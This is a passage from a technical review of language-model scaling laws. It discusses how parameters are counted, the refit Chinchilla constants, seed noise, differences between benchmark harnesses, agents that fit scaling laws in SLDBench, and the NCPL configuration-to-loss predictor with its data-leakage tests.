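|---|---|---|---|
| Without embeddings | 25 million | 6.44 billion | 256 |
| With embeddings | 51 million | 6.65 billion | 131 |

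Suppose that the loss from finite model size is inversely proportional to the total number of parameters raised to the power 0.348, as in the refitted Chinchilla formula. This loss is then 5.4 times smaller for the larger of these two models. If embeddings are excluded, the larger model has 256 times as many parameters, and the same improvement gives an exponent of 0.306.

Differences in how parameters are counted help explain a well-known disagreement about how model size should grow with compute. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI concluded that the best model size grows with compute to the power 0.73. Hoffmann and colleagues later found an exponent of about 0.5. With ten times the compute, the best model would be 5.4 times as large under the first rule and 3.2 times as large under the second. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) attributes most of the difference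 to the fact that Kaplan and colleagues both left out the embedding parameters and studied small models, where those parameters make up a larger share of the total.

In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiments and reached a partly different explanation. They also found that Kaplan and colleagues had left out the compute used by the model's last layer, which has one output for each token in the vocabulary. But they attributed the rest of the gap to a warmup that was too long for small models and to optimizer settings that Kaplan's team had not tuned for each model size. After they corrected all three, their results closely matched those of Hoffmann and colleagues.

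Later studies have not settled on one way of counting parameters. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* lists seven studies that leave out embeddings and three that include them, and recommends reporting the total. The choice is especially important in tokenizer studies. The 24-layer models trained with 85 different tokenizers range from 0.98 to 1.60 billion parameters, although their layers are the same. A pool should store both counts, or the vocabulary size and model width needed to calculate one from the other.

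### What recovered data can correct

When a project publishes its losses only in a figure, outsiders can still recover them from the figure and use them to check the project's conclusions. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the constants Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind had published for the Chinchilla formula did not fit the data in the original plot. The published confidence intervals were also implausibly narrow, because intervals that narrow would have required more than 600,000 training runs and the DeepMind team had probably done fewer than 500.

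The correction has practical consequences. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter. For the same compute, the three versions of the formula recommend:

| Constants | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, rounded to two decimals in the exponents | 32 billion | 3.0 trillion | 93 |
| Original, unrounded | 41 billion | 2.4 trillion | 59 |
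| Refit by Besiroglu and colleagues | 73 billion | 1.3 trillion | 18 |

The refit agrees with how DeepMind trained Chinchilla and with the two other methods Hoffmann and colleagues used to find the best model size. Rounding alone changes the recommended ratio by more than half between the first two rows, so copying constants from a paper is risky.

In work on tokenizers, Tao and colleagues proposed a loss that compares each token's probability with how common the token is. They supported it with a figure showing a correlation of 0.989 with bits per character, which is closely related to bits per byte. To check this claim, Schaeffer and Koyejo read the 56 points off the figure and identified the model size of each. Larger models did better on both measures, which produced nearly all of the correlation. After they subtracted the average for each model size, the correlation fell to 0.057. It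 stayed between 0.046 and 0.067 when they moved every point randomly by up to one pixel, so errors in reading the figure can't explain the result.

### How much identical runs differ

Before treating a difference between two losses as real, a forecaster needs to know how much the loss varies with the seed alone. Published estimates of this variation differ widely. The earlier figure of up to 3.5% comes from Choshen and colleagues, who also give a maximum of 4%. In a sweep by Zhao and colleagues, the final losses of runs that differed only in their seed had a standard deviation of 0.006 nats. For the loss of 2.53 in the worked Chinchilla example, 3.5% is 0.089, about 15 times that standard deviation.

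Choshen and colleagues looked for the largest variation that anyone had reported, while a standard deviation describes the typical spread, so the two numbers measure different things. Part of their evidence comes from Sellam and colleagues' 2021 work on BERT, an older type of model that fills in missing words. Among six normally distributed runs with a standard deviation of 0.006, the gap between the best and the worst would be about 0.015 on average, which is still small.

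The sweep by Zhao and colleagues was also unusually well controlled. They trained a 124-million-parameter model for only 500 steps and always measured the loss on the same set of about 2 million tokens. A second sweep with the same model gave a standard deviation of 0.0087 in its pilot runs. Neither sweep tested larger models, longer runs or less stable settings, which could vary more. Even with the same seed, losses differed by 0.01 to 0.02 nats partway through training when Zhao and colleagues repeated runs on different machines.

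The right estimate of noise depends on which runs are being compared. Doubling the data in the Chinchilla example lowers the loss by 0.08, which would be unmistakable in a controlled sweep with a standard deviation of 0.006. Between two runs from separate projects, the same difference could be within the variation that Choshen and colleagues report, even before accounting for differences in text and tokenizer. Anyone pooling runs should therefore estimate noise separately for each source, from repeated runs if there are any.

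Choshen and colleagues also found a much larger gap between runs with the same name. The Pythia team fixed inconsistencies in its code and released a second version of its 6.9-billion-parameter model, and the losses of the two versions differ by 40%. In the Chinchilla example, raising the loss by 40% would require cutting the training data from 20 billion tokens to about 0.5 billion. The gap is far larger than seed noise, and it could come from the training or from how the loss was measured. Someone using a pool that identifies models only by name and size would mistake the two versions for repeats of one run and conclude that training is extremely noisy.

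### One benchmark, several scores

Benchmark scores can differ between projects even when the model and questions are the same, because they also depend on the evaluation harness, the software that turns each question into a prompt and marks the answer. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Meta's LLaMA 65B, whose published MMLU scores of 63.7% and 48.8% differ because they came from different harnesses.

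For multiple-choice questions, one common method lists the options in the prompt and compares the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D. Another leaves the options out and compares the probabilities of the full answers. Schaeffer and Koyejo illustrate the difference with a question about which safety equipment keeps mold spores out of the lungs. The model has to produce "B" under the first method and "breathing mask" under the second.

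The first method also tests whether the model can connect an answer to its letter, which small models often can't do. Schaeffer and Koyejo scored 49 released models with both methods on four benchmarks, and all 49 were at chance with the first, so those scores can't show which model is better. Chance can also differ from 25%. A model that assigns equal probability to all letters gets 22.95% on MMLU because the scoring code breaks ties in favor of the first option.

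When full answers are scored, the result also depends on how the scoring code treats length. A longer answer usually has a lower probability because it contains more tokens. Suppose the correct answer is "breathing mask", and a model gives it a log-probability of −9.8 and gives "lead apron" −8.0. The apron has the higher total, so the model is marked wrong. Dividing by the number of characters gives −0.70 for the mask and −0.80 for the apron, so the same model is marked right. The most widely used open harness reports both versions, as "acc" and "acc_norm", and a table labelled "accuracy" could contain either.

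When a model writes out its answer, the score can also depend on the sampling temperature, the number of attempts and the text that ends generation. Batzner and colleagues note that the same weights can produce different outputs when run by a different provider or with a different version of the software. If each project in a pool evaluates its own models, differences like these can be mistaken for the effect of a training choice.

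### A common format for results

The EvalEval Coalition, a collaboration of evaluation researchers, created *Every Eval Ever* to make such differences visible. It provides a shared format for results and a public repository. Each record lists who ran the evaluation, which model they tested, how they accessed it, the generation settings, and what the score means, including whether higher is better. Converters translate the output of three popular harnesses into this format. By May 2026 the repository had more than 200,000 aggregate results covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks.

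The format accepts incomplete records because a strict standard would exclude most existing results. Unknown settings stay blank instead of being filled with defaults. The repository also keeps conflicting results, so both LLaMA scores can appear, each with the harness that produced it. A forecaster can then see that the scores shouldn't be combined, but the records don't provide a way to convert one into the other. The format also can't recover settings that the original source of an old result left out.

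Choshen and colleagues point to a related project, DOVE, which aims to collect language model evaluations on a large scale. DOVE's first author, Eliya Habba, also worked on *Every Eval Ever*.

For repairing old scores, the most useful part of the shared format is an optional file with the prompt, output and score for each question. Researchers can use the outputs to rescore every model's answers under one rule. To switch between the two ways of treating answer length, they would also need the log-probability of every option, not just the model's final choice.

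## Scaling laws fitted across many model families

Losses from different projects are hard to compare, but a researcher can fit a separate scaling law to each model family and compare only the laws' percentage errors. Choshen and colleagues did this with their collection of 485 models, estimating more than 1,000 laws to learn which runs to include in a fit and how accurate the forecasts are.

Few projects publish enough for this kind of study. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling and found that only 17 provided their scores or checkpoints and only 19 provided analysis code. Of the papers that reported how many data points they used to fit each law, most used fewer than 50.

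### Predicting a family's largest model

For each family, Choshen and colleagues set aside the largest model, fitted the Chinchilla formula to the smaller ones by least squares, and used it to predict the largest model's loss. They left out families with fewer than three models. They could get many laws from one family by varying the number of models in the fit, the size of the largest model included, and how much of each training run they used.

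They measured error on checkpoints they describe as near the end of training, but their formal definition includes every checkpoint after the first 30% of the run.

They put the best error one can typically expect at about 4%, which is partly a judgment about what is useful, since many effects that developers care about are larger. In the experiments they surveyed, switching to a different kind of training data changed the loss by about 10%, and training on 30 times as many tokens changed it by 50%. A law with an error of up to 20% can therefore still distinguish between some options. Errors can also be far below 4%, as with Marin's largest Delphi run.

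Two simple forecasts that involve no extrapolation were used to test whether a scaling law was needed at all. One repeats the lowest loss among the smaller models, and the other repeats the loss of the smaller model that used the most compute. Their error averaged 18% and was almost never below 5%. In the refitted Chinchilla formula, the 1-billion-parameter example has a loss of 2.53, which is 18% higher than the 2.14 of a model with nine times the parameters and nine times the data. A scaling law with a 4% error would be off by less than a quarter of that gap.

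### Choosing runs for the fit

Data from the start of training can make a fit less accurate, because losses often spike or rise there and the formula has no term for this. For some families, including OPT and Pythia, Choshen and colleagues got errors above 15% even when they used all the data. Dropping every checkpoint from the first 10 billion training tokens reduced these errors to 4–10%. Dropping fewer tokens gave noisier results, and dropping more made little difference.

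This cutoff comes from families of large models. It would remove 40% of the curve from the StepLaw run with 25 billion tokens and the entire curve from the 1,058-step Marin run. Anyone with a pool of small runs would need a different cutoff.

Choshen and colleagues consider five models a safe number for fitting a scaling law, and the models can be small. In the GPT, Gopher and OPT families, the four smallest models were enough to forecast with an error below 10%. In Pythia, the very smallest models gave poor forecasts, but forecasts for a model 34 times larger could still be reliable.

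Having more models mainly protects the forecast against a bad one. Adding a larger model to the fit usually helps because it is closer in size to the target, but adding Pythia 2.8B made the forecast worse. The usual way to look for such a model is cross-validation, which leaves out each model size in turn and predicts it from the others. This didn't work, because in 58% of cases removing the model that was hardest to predict worsened the final forecast more than removing any other. That model was hard to predict because the remaining ones were a poor basis for prediction, so the fit needed it most.

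Poor tuning may also produce bad data points. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), small models are much more sensitive to their hyperparameters than large ones, and scaling laws appear only among fully tuned runs. A pool of small runs with default settings could therefore show a misleading trend even if it contains far more than five models.

Choshen and colleagues had to read these patterns off separate results for individual families. They wanted to combine the families into one map of how the error depends on the number of models, their size and the length of training, but the published families have models of different sizes and cover different ranges, so they couldn't make the map informative. They therefore give no general recipe for dividing a budget among preliminary runs, and "five models" is a rule of thumb from a few families.

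### Borrowing constants from another family

The full Chinchilla formula can't be fitted to a new family that has only one model size, because the number of parameters N never changes. E + A/N^α is then a single number, and the data can't show how much of it would disappear in a larger model. Choshen and colleagues therefore took A and α from values that Muennighoff and colleagues had published for other models, and fitted E, B and β to the checkpoints of one run in the new family.

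There is some reason to expect this to work, because the five constants don't vary independently, though all of them differ between families, often by a lot. Families with a larger A also have a larger α. The same holds for B and β in most families, and the main exceptions are those trained on several passes over the same data. Three combinations of the five constants account for 99.49% of the variation.

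A scaling law with borrowed constants predicted the loss of OLMo 7B to within 1% from checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model. This accuracy is less surprising because the borrowed constants only had to predict a small change in loss. With the refitted Chinchilla constants, going from 1 to 7 billion parameters lowers the loss by about 0.18. An error of a quarter in that drop would put the forecast off by less than 2%.

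The same method failed on OPT-175B, with errors of 37%, 25% and 15% from three successively larger starting models, the largest of which had 30 billion parameters. The problem may lie in the OPT curves themselves, since OPT's ordinary scaling laws were also poor until Choshen and colleagues dropped the first 10 billion tokens. The difference in size doesn't explain the failure, since OPT-175B is about six times the size of its largest starting model, while OLMo 7B is seven times the size of its starting model. The borrowed constants are also an unlikely cause. In the refitted formula, the whole size term for a 13-billion-parameter model is only about 0.15, which is far too small to produce a 25% error unless loss depends on size much more strongly in OPT than elsewhere.

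The method also failed for T5-Pile, which has an encoder-decoder architecture, unlike most of the other families. A forecaster who borrows constants cannot tell in advance whether the new family will behave like OLMo or OPT. A second model size in the new family would provide a check.

### Whether to use unfinished runs

A training run produces one final loss but hundreds of intermediate ones. Including them all would make a pool of runs much more informative, but many researchers consider using the intermediate losses invalid because of the learning-rate schedule.

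Part of the drop in loss comes only when the learning rate decays, as in Marin's 8B run. The most common schedule lowers the rate along half a cosine wave, often to 10% of its peak, so halfway through a run it is still at 55% of the peak. Lengthening or shortening a run also changes which schedule would have been best from the start, as *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) points out. *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules* (Luo, Wen and colleagues, 2025) states that fitting the usual formula to intermediate steps introduces bias.

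Hoffmann and colleagues had suspected that this bias explained why their advice on model size differed from Kaplan and colleagues'. Kaplan's schedule was so long that, at the compute budgets studied, the best models would have completed less than 1.5% of the decay. Porian and colleagues tested the idea by giving every run a cosine decay matched to its own length. This lowered the exponent for the best model size only from 0.60 to 0.57. When they instead tuned the optimizer for each model size and used no decay, the exponent was 0.50, in line with Hoffmann and colleagues' result.

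However, adding the decay substantially lowered the loss at both large and small scales. If leaving it out raises all the losses by a similar amount, the best model size stays about the same, but every predicted loss is too high. Unfinished runs may therefore be good enough for choosing a model size but still give a biased forecast of the final loss.

Choshen and colleagues fitted scaling laws to data from the whole of each training run except the start, although they described the practice as "unprincipled". Forecasts were significantly and consistently worse when the fits used only the end of each run.

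This is probably partly because the formula has five constants and most families have few models. If all the models in a family trained on the same number of tokens, their final losses can't be used to estimate B and β in the data term B/D^β. Intermediate checkpoints can, and a somewhat biased estimate can be better than a nearly arbitrary one.

The test was also favorable to unfinished runs, because many of the checkpoints that the laws had to predict came from the middle of the largest model's run, when the learning rate was still high too. If the small and large models in a family follow similar schedules, much of the bias affects both equally and cancels out. The result is good evidence for using intermediate checkpoints within a family, but much weaker evidence that a half-finished run from one project can stand in for a completed short run from another. Choshen and colleagues suggest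 that ignoring the schedule may be why the laws fit the start of training so badly, and recommend that future formulas include it.

### Laws that include the learning rate

Tissue, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Scaling Law with Learning Rate Annealing*, proposed a formula for the loss at every step s of a run:

L(s) = L₀ + A · S₁^(−α) − C · S₂

S₁ is the sum of the learning rates at all steps so far, which roughly measures how far training has moved the weights. S₂ measures how much the learning rate has fallen. Each reduction takes effect gradually, over about 1,000 steps, because the loss lags behind changes in the learning rate. For a model with 594 million parameters and a peak learning rate of 0.0002, the fit gave L₀ = 2.628, A = 0.429, α = 0.550 and C = 0.411.

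These constants make it possible to estimate the bias from unfinished runs. The table compares the predicted loss at the end of a completed run with the predicted loss halfway through a run twice as long. Both runs follow a cosine schedule that ends at zero, and the calculation ignores warmup.

| Steps so far | Completed run | Midpoint of a run twice as long |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 2.840 | 2.814 |
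| 100,000 | 2.667 | 2.680 |

At 100,000 steps, the unfinished run has the higher loss, as the objection predicts, but at 20,000 steps its loss is lower. Its learning rate has stayed higher, so S₁ is 3.3 instead of 2.0, and at this early stage the extra movement reduces the loss more than the decay would. The bias can therefore change sign with the length of the run.

Tissue and colleagues fitted their formula to two runs of 20,000 steps, one with a constant learning rate and one with a cosine schedule. They used it to predict the full curves of 60,000-step runs with schedules not included in the fit, with an average error of about 0.2%. One of these schedules raised the learning rate again several times, which neither fitted run had done.

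They also added terms for model size, and this version predicted the curve of a 1.2-billion-parameter model from the curves of smaller ones. The formula without these terms closely matched the published curves of BLOOM-176B and OLMo-1B, but they had fitted it to each curve it described, which is much easier than forecasting.

Tissue and colleagues estimate that their method needs less than 1% of the compute of the usual approach. With cosine schedules, getting 100 final losses at intervals of 1,000 steps takes 100 separate runs and 5.05 million training steps in total, while one run of 50,000 steps gives more than 100 points for their formula. But the points on one curve share a seed, a dataset and a peak learning rate, so they contain much less information than 100 separate runs.

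Luo and colleagues found that after a sudden cut in the learning rate, the loss keeps falling for longer than Tissue and colleagues' formula implies. They replaced the formula's last term with a sum over all learning-rate reductions, in which each reduction's benefit levels off according to a power law. On unseen schedules, this lowered the mean absolute error from 0.0071 to 0.0053 for a 400-million-parameter model and from 0.0068 to 0.0038 for a 100-million-parameter model.

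The new law also predicted the final loss of a 128,000-step run with less than a third of the error of a Chinchilla-style fit. The Chinchilla-style fit used the final losses of six cosine runs of up to 72,000 steps, while the new law used the full loss curves of two 24,000-step runs, which took about a fifth of the compute. In a more demanding test, models were trained with a schedule found by searching for the lowest predicted loss. Their loss was more than 0.02 lower than with the cosine schedule, so the law had correctly identified a better schedule that nobody had yet tried.

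The law's accuracy declines for long runs and high peak learning rates. Luo and colleagues attribute this to simplifications such as ignoring differences in warmup. Others have built on the approach. *Puro-2B* (2026) adapts the law to an effective learning rate for a selected group of weights, and *Functional Scaling Laws in Kernel Regression* (2025) derives full loss curves under several schedules for a simpler kind of model.

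These laws have two drawbacks for pooled data. They need the learning rate at every step, and many public records, such as those of the pretraining runs in TEA LEAVES, lack even the shape of the schedule. Their constants also apply to only one combination of data, batch size and peak learning rate. Someone pooling runs could use such a law to correct the unfinished runs of a well-documented project, but would have to refit it for the next project.

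### AI agents that fit scaling laws

In all of these studies, a person chose the formula and the runs. SLDBench, a benchmark by Lin and colleagues, tests whether AI agents can find the formula. In each of eight scenarios, the agents receive the results of completed experiments and must write a law that predicts the results of larger experiments. *SLDBench v2* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that SLDAgent, the agent built for the original benchmark, extrapolated better on that benchmark's tasks than established human-devised laws.

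Meng and colleagues expanded the benchmark and added a version in which the agents must also choose the experiments. They collected 127 scenarios from public papers, repositories and training logs, and kept 30 that a standard power law predicts poorly. In the passive setting, an agent receives all the available results. In the active setting, it receives a catalogue of experiments and the resources each one uses, usually measured as the compute it originally took. The agent requests results in batches, revises its scaling law and decides when to stop. It has no resource limit, but Meng and colleagues report its resource use alongside its accuracy. Both settings use the same hidden test runs, which are larger than any in the catalogue.

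The score is R², where 1 is a perfect forecast and 0 is no better than predicting the average of the test results. Each of eight agent systems attempted every task three times in each setting. Four of them, with the standard power law for comparison, scored as follows:

| System | Median R², all results given | Median R², agent buys results | Median share of the full cost spent |
|---|---|---|---|
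| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.751 | 0.570 | 4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.728 | 0.514 | 35% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.753 | 0.255 | 8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.723 | 0.235 | 18% |
| Standard power law | 0.455 | | 100% |

With all the results available, the eight systems perform almost equally well, and all of them beat the standard law. Part of this lead arises because Meng and colleagues selected tasks on which that law does badly. When the agents have to buy their data, the typical error grows by a factor of 1.5 to 4.7, depending on the system. The share of runs that fail completely (no valid score, or an R² of zero or below) rises from 11.4% to 31.7%.

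The difficulty in the active setting comes from choosing which experiments to buy, not from buying results in stages. In 67 active runs, the agent bought the whole catalogue, and its forecasts were about as good as in the passive setting. Agents prefer cheap experiments, which are mostly small, and different scaling laws can make similar predictions for small runs but different ones for large runs.

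DeepSeek V4 Pro failed in a way that closely resembles the problem with borrowed constants when it had to predict the image-segmentation error of vision models in 22 groups, each with its own architecture and training objective. It bought eight results in each of four cheap groups to learn the shape of the curve. In 14 other groups it bought only two early results each, and it assumed that the same exponent applied to every group. Its R² was −10.8, and those 14 groups accounted for 96% of the squared error. A few larger experiments in them could have shown whether the exponent held there.

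Meng and colleagues also fitted the standard law to experiments chosen by simple rules. With 2% of the compute needed to run every experiment, choosing the experiments that used the least compute in each group gave a median R² of −1.46. Taking the groups in the same order but sampling across each group's full range of compute gave about 0. So the advice that many small models can replace a few large ones holds only if the models also differ enough in scale to show the shape of the curve.

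An algorithm can choose experiments well if it is given the formula to fit. *Spend Less, Fit Better* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that picks the runs expected to be most useful for predicting targets that require a lot of compute. It was often nearly as accurate as fitting all the experiments, while using about 10% of the training budget. The agents in SLDBench v2 have a harder task because they must also find the formula, and an early experiment that suggests the wrong one can misdirect all their later choices. Their results also vary greatly between attempts. On 20% to 47% of the tasks, depending on the system, R² was positive in some attempts and negative in others.

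## Predicting final loss from a run's configuration

The Chinchilla formula and its extensions for the learning rate leave out most of a run's settings. Zhang and colleagues tried to predict the final loss from the whole configuration. Nobody knows a formula for that, so they trained a neural network on finished runs and called it a Neural Configuration-to-Performance Scaling Law (NCPL).

### How NCPL works

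Zhang and colleagues fitted a Chinchilla baseline to each project's best runs. NCPL's network predicts only the residual, which is the difference between a configuration's final loss and that baseline.

The network takes the configuration as a list of named fields, such as "optimizer: adamw" and "learning rate: 0.000977". The list also includes the source project, model shape, number of training tokens, learning-rate schedule, weight decay and batch size. Qwen3-1.7B, an open language model with 1.7 billion parameters, processes the list. It treats the words as ordinary text, but a small added network turns each number into a single input so the model doesn't have to process it digit by digit. A final layer converts the model's internal state at the end of the list into one number, the predicted residual.

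Zhang and colleagues first trained only the added parts for 20 passes over the data, then the whole model for 1,000 passes. To make a forecast, they add the predicted residual to the baseline. If the baseline for a planned run is 2.90 and the network predicts a residual of 0.02, the forecast is 2.92.

### The runs and the split

The 2,549 Marin runs come from the logs of *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025), which compared eleven optimizers on models of four sizes. The other 2,581 runs come from the StepLaw study, *Predictable Scale* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025).

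Zhang and colleagues reserved all 1,109 runs of models with more than 430 million parameters as a test of extrapolation. The largest of these models has 1.2 billion parameters, and some of the reserved runs used up to ten times the compute of any training run. The researchers grouped the other 4,021 runs by optimizer, model size and data size, and put each whole group into either the training set or a second test set. This gave 3,225 training runs and 796 test runs within the training range. A network with 1.7 billion parameters could easily memorize 3,225 examples in 1,000 passes, so its error on the training runs would be weak evidence of how well it predicts new ones.

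### Errors within and beyond the training range

The table gives the mean absolute error in the final loss. XGBoost is a standard method that combines many decision trees. The last row uses a separate Chinchilla formula for each optimizer, which is possible only for Marin because StepLaw always used AdamW.

| Predictor | Marin, within range | Marin, beyond range | StepLaw, within range | StepLaw, beyond range |
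|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCPL | 0.0109 | 0.0168 | 0.0097 | 0.0223 |
| Same network without language pretraining | 0.0119 | 0.0207 | 0.0090 | 0.0225 |
| Network of 135 million parameters without language pretraining | 0.0140 | 0.0266 | 0.0082 | 0.0199 |
| XGBoost | 0.0188 | 0.0325 | 0.0095 | 0.0246 |
| Chinchilla formula | 0.0566 | 0.0240 | 0.0704 | 0.0440 |
| Chinchilla formula for each optimizer | 0.0416 | 0.0211 | | |

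Within the training range, NCPL's error is 81% lower than the Chinchilla formula's on Marin and 86% lower on StepLaw. Beyond that range, it is 30% lower on Marin and 49% lower on StepLaw. Part of the large advantage within the range arises because the Chinchilla formula describes the best run at each size, so it mispredicts the many badly tuned runs in the pool.

The Chinchilla formula is more accurate beyond the range than within it, although extrapolation would normally be less accurate. For Marin, this is probably because Wen and colleagues tuned fewer settings on larger models, after learning from smaller ones which settings mattered, so fewer of the large runs were far from the best. The fairest comparison for these large runs is with the separate formula for each optimizer, and NCPL's error is 20% lower.

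XGBoost and the networks without language pretraining match or beat NCPL on StepLaw within the range, and the smallest network is the most accurate in both StepLaw columns. The StepLaw runs vary mainly in learning rate and batch size. Li and colleagues found that the loss forms a smooth bowl over these two settings, with a flat area near the minimum, so a simple method can learn it. On Marin, where the optimizer and many other settings change together, language pretraining lowers the error from 0.0207 to 0.0168 beyond the range. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the pretrained model contains some knowledge about training.

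NCPL learned how some settings interact. The Lion optimizer needs much more weight decay than AdamW, about 0.6 compared with 0.1 in Wen and colleagues' experiments. NCPL correctly predicted that weight decay of 0.4 or more would help Lion and hurt AdamW for models with 520 million parameters, which were not in its training data.

A second version of NCPL predicts the loss at any point in a run, still from the configuration alone. Its average error on Marin was 0.025 within the range and 0.036 beyond it.

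### What the baseline contributes

Zhang and colleagues also trained the network to predict the loss directly, without a baseline. The error rose only from 0.011 to 0.013 within the Marin range, but it rose nearly ninefold beyond it, from 0.017 to 0.150. On StepLaw, the error beyond the range rose from 0.022 to 0.099.

The network without a baseline still ranked the larger Marin runs almost as well as NCPL did, with a rank correlation between predicted and actual losses of 0.926, compared with 0.930. But its predictions were off in overall level, because large models reach lower losses than the small models in its training data. The root-mean-square error, which gives more weight to large errors, was 0.158, only slightly higher than the mean absolute error, so most forecasts were off by a similar amount.

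Most of NCPL's extrapolation to larger models therefore comes from the Chinchilla formula, and the network adds a correction for the settings. If the formula is wrong, NCPL usually is too. At StepLaw's largest size, 1.07 billion parameters, the formula's loss forecasts were too high, and so were NCPL's.

Only two of the four Marin model sizes, about 130 and 300 million parameters, are below the cutoff. That is too few to determine the three constants (E, A and α) that relate loss to model size in the Chinchilla formula. Many combinations of these constants fit both sizes equally well but predict different losses at 1.2 billion parameters. The Marin baseline's fitted combination happened to extrapolate well in the test, but the same method might not in another project with only two sizes.

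### Using NCPL to choose settings

A forecaster can choose settings for a planned run by using NCPL to predict the loss for a grid of configurations and picking the one with the lowest predicted loss. Zhang and colleagues chose the learning rate and batch size this way for 17 StepLaw combinations of model size and data size, 12 of them beyond the training range. The resulting losses were comparable to those from settings chosen with the power laws of Li and colleagues, which are designed specifically for these two settings.

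Ranking configurations is easier than predicting their loss, because an error shared equally by all configurations of the same size doesn't change their order. The differences that matter are small. Wen and colleagues adopted a new value for a setting if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003. They also found that one poorly chosen setting could reverse the ranking of two optimizers even when the loss stayed within 0.02 of the best. NCPL's average error beyond the Marin range is 0.017, so it could rank optimizers reliably only if much of that error were the same for all of them.

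Beyond the training range, NCPL tends to recommend learning rates that are too high, especially for the largest models. Zhang and colleagues suspect that its recommendations stay too close to the rates that worked for the small models it trained on. The power law of Li and colleagues gives a rough idea of how large this error could be. For a fixed amount of data, the law makes the best learning rate proportional to model size to the power −0.713. The best rate therefore falls by roughly half from 430 million to 1.07 billion parameters, so a predictor that kept the smaller model's rate would recommend one about twice as high as it should.

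Zhang and colleagues call their study a proof of concept and list several other gaps in the data:

- Each setting takes only a few values. The StepLaw grid has eight learning rates, each about 1.4 times the one before, and eight batch sizes, each double the one before. Predictions for values in between are less reliable.
- Some settings hardly vary. AdamW has two momentum coefficients and a small constant that prevents division by zero, and the projects rarely changed any of them.
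- The runs use only two pretraining datasets, one for each project.
- No run uses a mixture-of-experts model or linear attention, a cheaper alternative to the standard attention mechanism.

More runs of the same kind wouldn't fill these gaps. The network couldn't learn how changing AdamW's momentum coefficients affects the loss from a thousand more runs that all use the usual values.

### Near-copies in the training data

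*Model validation in machine learning* (2026) defines leakage as a model's developers using information that wouldn't be available for the real prediction. In a pool of training runs, the most common source is probably the sweep. Wen and colleagues tuned each optimizer by changing one setting at a time and keeping the best value. In one AdamW example, doubling the warmup from 1,000 to 2,000 steps lowered the validation loss from 3.298 to 3.282. Halving the batch size then lowered it to 3.263, and loosening the limit on gradient size didn't change it.

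Someone who knew one loss in this sequence could guess the next to within 0.02 without knowing what warmup or batch size does. That margin is close to NCPL's average error beyond the training range. A random split puts near-copies of most test runs in the training set, so a good score may not carry over to a new sweep.

NCPL's split prevents the most direct leakage between training and test runs by keeping runs with the same optimizer, model size and data size together. But the training set contains runs of the same optimizer with slightly more or less data, and runs of other optimizers at the same size. These runs share a codebase, a dataset and a validation set with the test runs. The split is a fair test for a team that wants to extend its own experiments to larger models, but it doesn't show how accurate NCPL would be on another team's runs.

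Studies in other fields have measured how much related examples can raise a score. *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* (2026) predicts how soon programmers will remove lines of code, and scores the predictions by concordance, the share of pairs of lines in the correct order:

| How the data were split | Concordance |
|---|---|
| By file | 0.83 |
| By commit (a set of changes saved together) | about 0.75 |
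| Forward in time | 0.72 |

The predictor used only facts known when a programmer added each line of code. Its score was still too high because lines from the same commit often have the same outcome, and splitting the data by file puts some of them in the training set and others in the test set. Similarly, a run's configuration is known in advance, and runs from the same sweep tend to have similar results.

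Inspecting a predictor may not reveal this kind of leakage. *When Cell Crops Share a Parent* (2026) studied image classifiers trained on cells cropped from larger microscope images. Some classifiers retained little measurable information about which image a cell came from, but still did better on a cell when the training set contained others from the same image. The study recommends splitting the data by original image and reporting what fraction of test cells share an image with a cell in the training set. Anyone pooling training runs could similarly report what fraction of test runs share a sweep with a run in the training set.

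### The TEA LEAVES re-test

Zhao and colleagues retrained NCPL on their own pool and tested it with three ways of choosing the training data. The first allowed other runs from the test run's sweep, the second excluded every sweep family that contained a test run, and the third excluded the test run's whole source project. Excluding the sweep families lowered the skill score from 0.79 to 0.28.

This doesn't mean that the original results were inflated by the same amount, because Zhao and colleagues adapted the predictor to their benchmark and changed much of the test:

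| | Original test | TEA LEAVES re-test |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The configuration, including names such as the optimizer's | The numeric settings and the first 20% of the curve |
| Target | Final loss, relative to a Chinchilla baseline | The logged loss at eight later points, rescaled using the start of the curve |
| Training | 1,020 passes, or almost 7,000 updates | 500 updates |
| Test runs | Pretraining runs from Marin and StepLaw | 300 pretraining and fine-tuning runs from Marin, DCLM, OLMoE and Open-R1 |
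| Kept out of training | Combinations of optimizer, model size and data size, and all larger models | Sweep families or whole projects |
| Score | Average error in the loss | Skill compared with repeating the last observed value |

The two tests also use different definitions of related runs. In the re-test, runs that differ only in model size or training length can belong to the same sweep family. Zhang and colleagues deliberately train on the smaller runs and test on the larger ones. Under the re-test's stricter rule, much of their out-of-range test would probably count as "sweep seen".

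The mean absolute errors in the re-test show that the drop was very uneven:

| Test runs | Sweep seen | Sweep removed | Project removed | Repeating the last value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marin, pretraining | 0.192 | 0.216 | 0.303 | 0.533 |
| DCLM, pretraining | 0.152 | 0.384 | 0.328 | 0.495 |
| OLMoE, pretraining | 0.234 | 0.513 | 0.435 | 0.575 |
| Marin, fine-tuning | 0.005 | 0.061 | 0.032 | 0.097 |
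| Open-R1, fine-tuning | 0.082 | 0.191 | 0.094 | 0.108 |
| **Skill, all groups** | **0.79** | **0.28** | **0.46** | **0** |

Marin pretraining is the closest to the original task, and the error rose by only 12% there. Other Marin sweeps remained in the pool and apparently provided most of the information the predictor needed. Removing all Marin pretraining runs raised the error much more, from 0.216 to 0.303.

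The error changed most for Marin fine-tuning, where it grew about twelvefold. All 100 of these test runs came from a single sweep, which also supplied 69 of the 71 related runs in the pool. The predictor could interpolate when the sweep was available, but removing it left only two fine-tuning runs from Marin.

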